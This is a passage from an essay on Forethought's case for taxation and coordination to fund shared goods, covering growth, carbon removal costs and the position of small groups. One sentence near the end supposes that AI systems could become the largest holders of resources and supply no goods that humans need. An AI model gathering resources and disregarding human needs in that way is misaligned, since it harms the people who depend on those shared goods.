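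For these reasons, Forethought favours spreading power widely and having a government, or a small number of governments, that can tax people for goods they vote for. The government could also guard against vacuum decay. Taxation can keep shares equal. In the bottom row of the table, everybody pays $9,900 and keeps $100, so everyone still owns one ten-billionth of all private wealth. But each person has lost sole control of 99 percent of their resources. Ten sovereign groups would have kept that control, but without an agreement they would have bought none of the moral public good.

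Forethought qualifies this conclusion in several ways. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes whatever those causes achieve per dollar, and coordination would not make them give more. A government can tax a minority to fund things the minority does not value, and voters may agree on something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment. Shared goals could also make a population easier to threaten, because one threat would work on everybody. Forethought does not expect this to leave the threatened people worse off overall by their own standards, though it could be bad for those who care most about preventing terrible outcomes.

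Carlsmith's optimism is reasonable where groups are few, can observe one another and can punish cheating. A group's share is useful there because it gives the others a reason to make a deal with it. But it is the deal that protects the shared good, so a group that kept its share and made no deals would not have that protection.

### Paying for everything out of growth

If AI makes the world much richer, a single group might be able to solve a shared problem without other groups' agreement. Suppose the remedy costs 3 percent of today's world output. A group with a tenth of that output would have to spend 30 percent of its income, which hardly any government could persuade people to accept. If the world economy grew tenfold and the group kept its share, the same remedy would cost it 3 percent of its income.

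The group would also have a better reason to pay. Let world output be 100, so the group earns 10 and the remedy costs 3. If the problem destroys a tenth of everyone's income, the group loses 1 a year and would not pay 3 to prevent that. After tenfold growth it earns 100 and loses 10, so it gains by paying the full 3 even if the other nine groups pay nothing.

This is probably the best of the replies, because it doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill. Its weakness is that it assumes the damage, and so the cost of the remedy, stays the same while the economy grows. If the cost also rises tenfold, the group again spends 30 percent of its income. If the cost rises with the square root of output, the group spends about 9.5 percent.

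Whether a tenfold boom would let the tenth group afford to remove the other nine groups' carbon depends on how clean the boom is. Those nine emit 39 billion tonnes a year. At $100 a tonne, a price that developers hope to reach, removing it would cost $3.9 trillion, which is somewhat over 3 percent of world output and more than a third of the tenth group's income. A boom on clean energy would make that affordable, but one no cleaner than today's economy would raise emissions to 390 billion tonnes, and removal would still take more than a third of the group's income.

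How much growth helps also depends on how contributions combine. Growth helps most with best-shot goods such as a vaccine design, which one rich group can supply to everyone. It can also help with threshold goods. The dam that cost 100 and was worth 46 to each group would be worth 460 to a group ten times richer with ten times as much to protect, so that group would build it alone if it still cost 100.

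Under the sum rule, growth lets the group buy more, but the group still falls short of the efficient amount. In the example where the total benefit was 100 ln G, a group with a tenth of the resources stopped paying at a supply of 10. If growth multiplies every stake by ten, the group pays for a supply of 100, which was efficient before the growth, but the efficient supply is now 1,000.

Growth does least for weakest-link goods. A rich group can offer to rebuild its neighbour's dyke or run its neighbour's laboratories safely, but the neighbour can refuse. Growth may also give more people the means to build a dangerous laboratory.

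Growth can make every group more willing to spend on shared goods, which is a reply to the further objection that rich groups may not want to spend their new wealth this way. An appendix to Forethought's article shows that one rich owner often gives more to a shared good than many uncoordinated owners with the same total wealth, because one person's private wants are easier to satisfy. Growth can have a similar effect on each group. Suppose private spending of x is worth √x to a group and each unit of the shared good is worth 0.05. The group spends its first 100 on itself and gives the rest to the shared good. If ten groups each grow from 50 to 500, each goes from giving nothing to giving 400.

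But that requires an extra dollar of personal projects to be worth less to people as they get richer. In Forethought's table, it is always worth 0.025. If the 10 billion people acting separately became ten times richer, they would spend all of the extra $900 trillion on personal projects.

Fast, clean growth would therefore let a group with a tenth of the resources secure some goods that it cannot secure now, mainly those that one supplier can provide for everyone. To do so, the group would need to keep its share as the economy grew, which is the most that share preservation could require. It would still have to get through the years before that growth without damage that later spending could not repair.

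### The luck of being small

A small group may not need to supply anything. In the earlier example, where a group with 30 percent of the world's resources supplied the good for seven smaller ones, each small group netted 34, while the large one netted only 24 for every tenth of the world's resources it held. The small groups did better than their share, so a defender could say that counting shares understates how safe small groups are.

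This is true as long as the large group keeps paying, but in the example it has little reason to. If it refused, the small groups would buy a smaller supply between them, and the large group would enjoy that for free. It would net 69 instead of 72, while each small group would lose about 12. The large group could threaten to refuse unless the small groups gave it money, votes or military bases.

Large suppliers do make such demands. The United States complained for decades that its allies relied on American defence spending, and in 2025, under heavy American pressure, NATO members agreed to raise their defence and related spending to 5 percent of output by 2035.

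The large group also chooses what to supply. A small country that relies on others to cool the planet gets the temperature they prefer, and one that relies on an outside AI company for information gets that company's standards of evidence. If AI systems that needed neither clean air nor living things became the largest holders of resources, they might supply none of these shared goods.

Being small is still an advantage where the supplier cannot easily withdraw the good, because a small group can then rely on what others have provided. Nobody can take back the eradication of smallpox from one country, and once a vaccine design or software repair is published, others can keep copies. But a climate, a safe laboratory and an honest public debate need continual maintenance, and a group that leaves this to others depends on them continuing to want the same thing.
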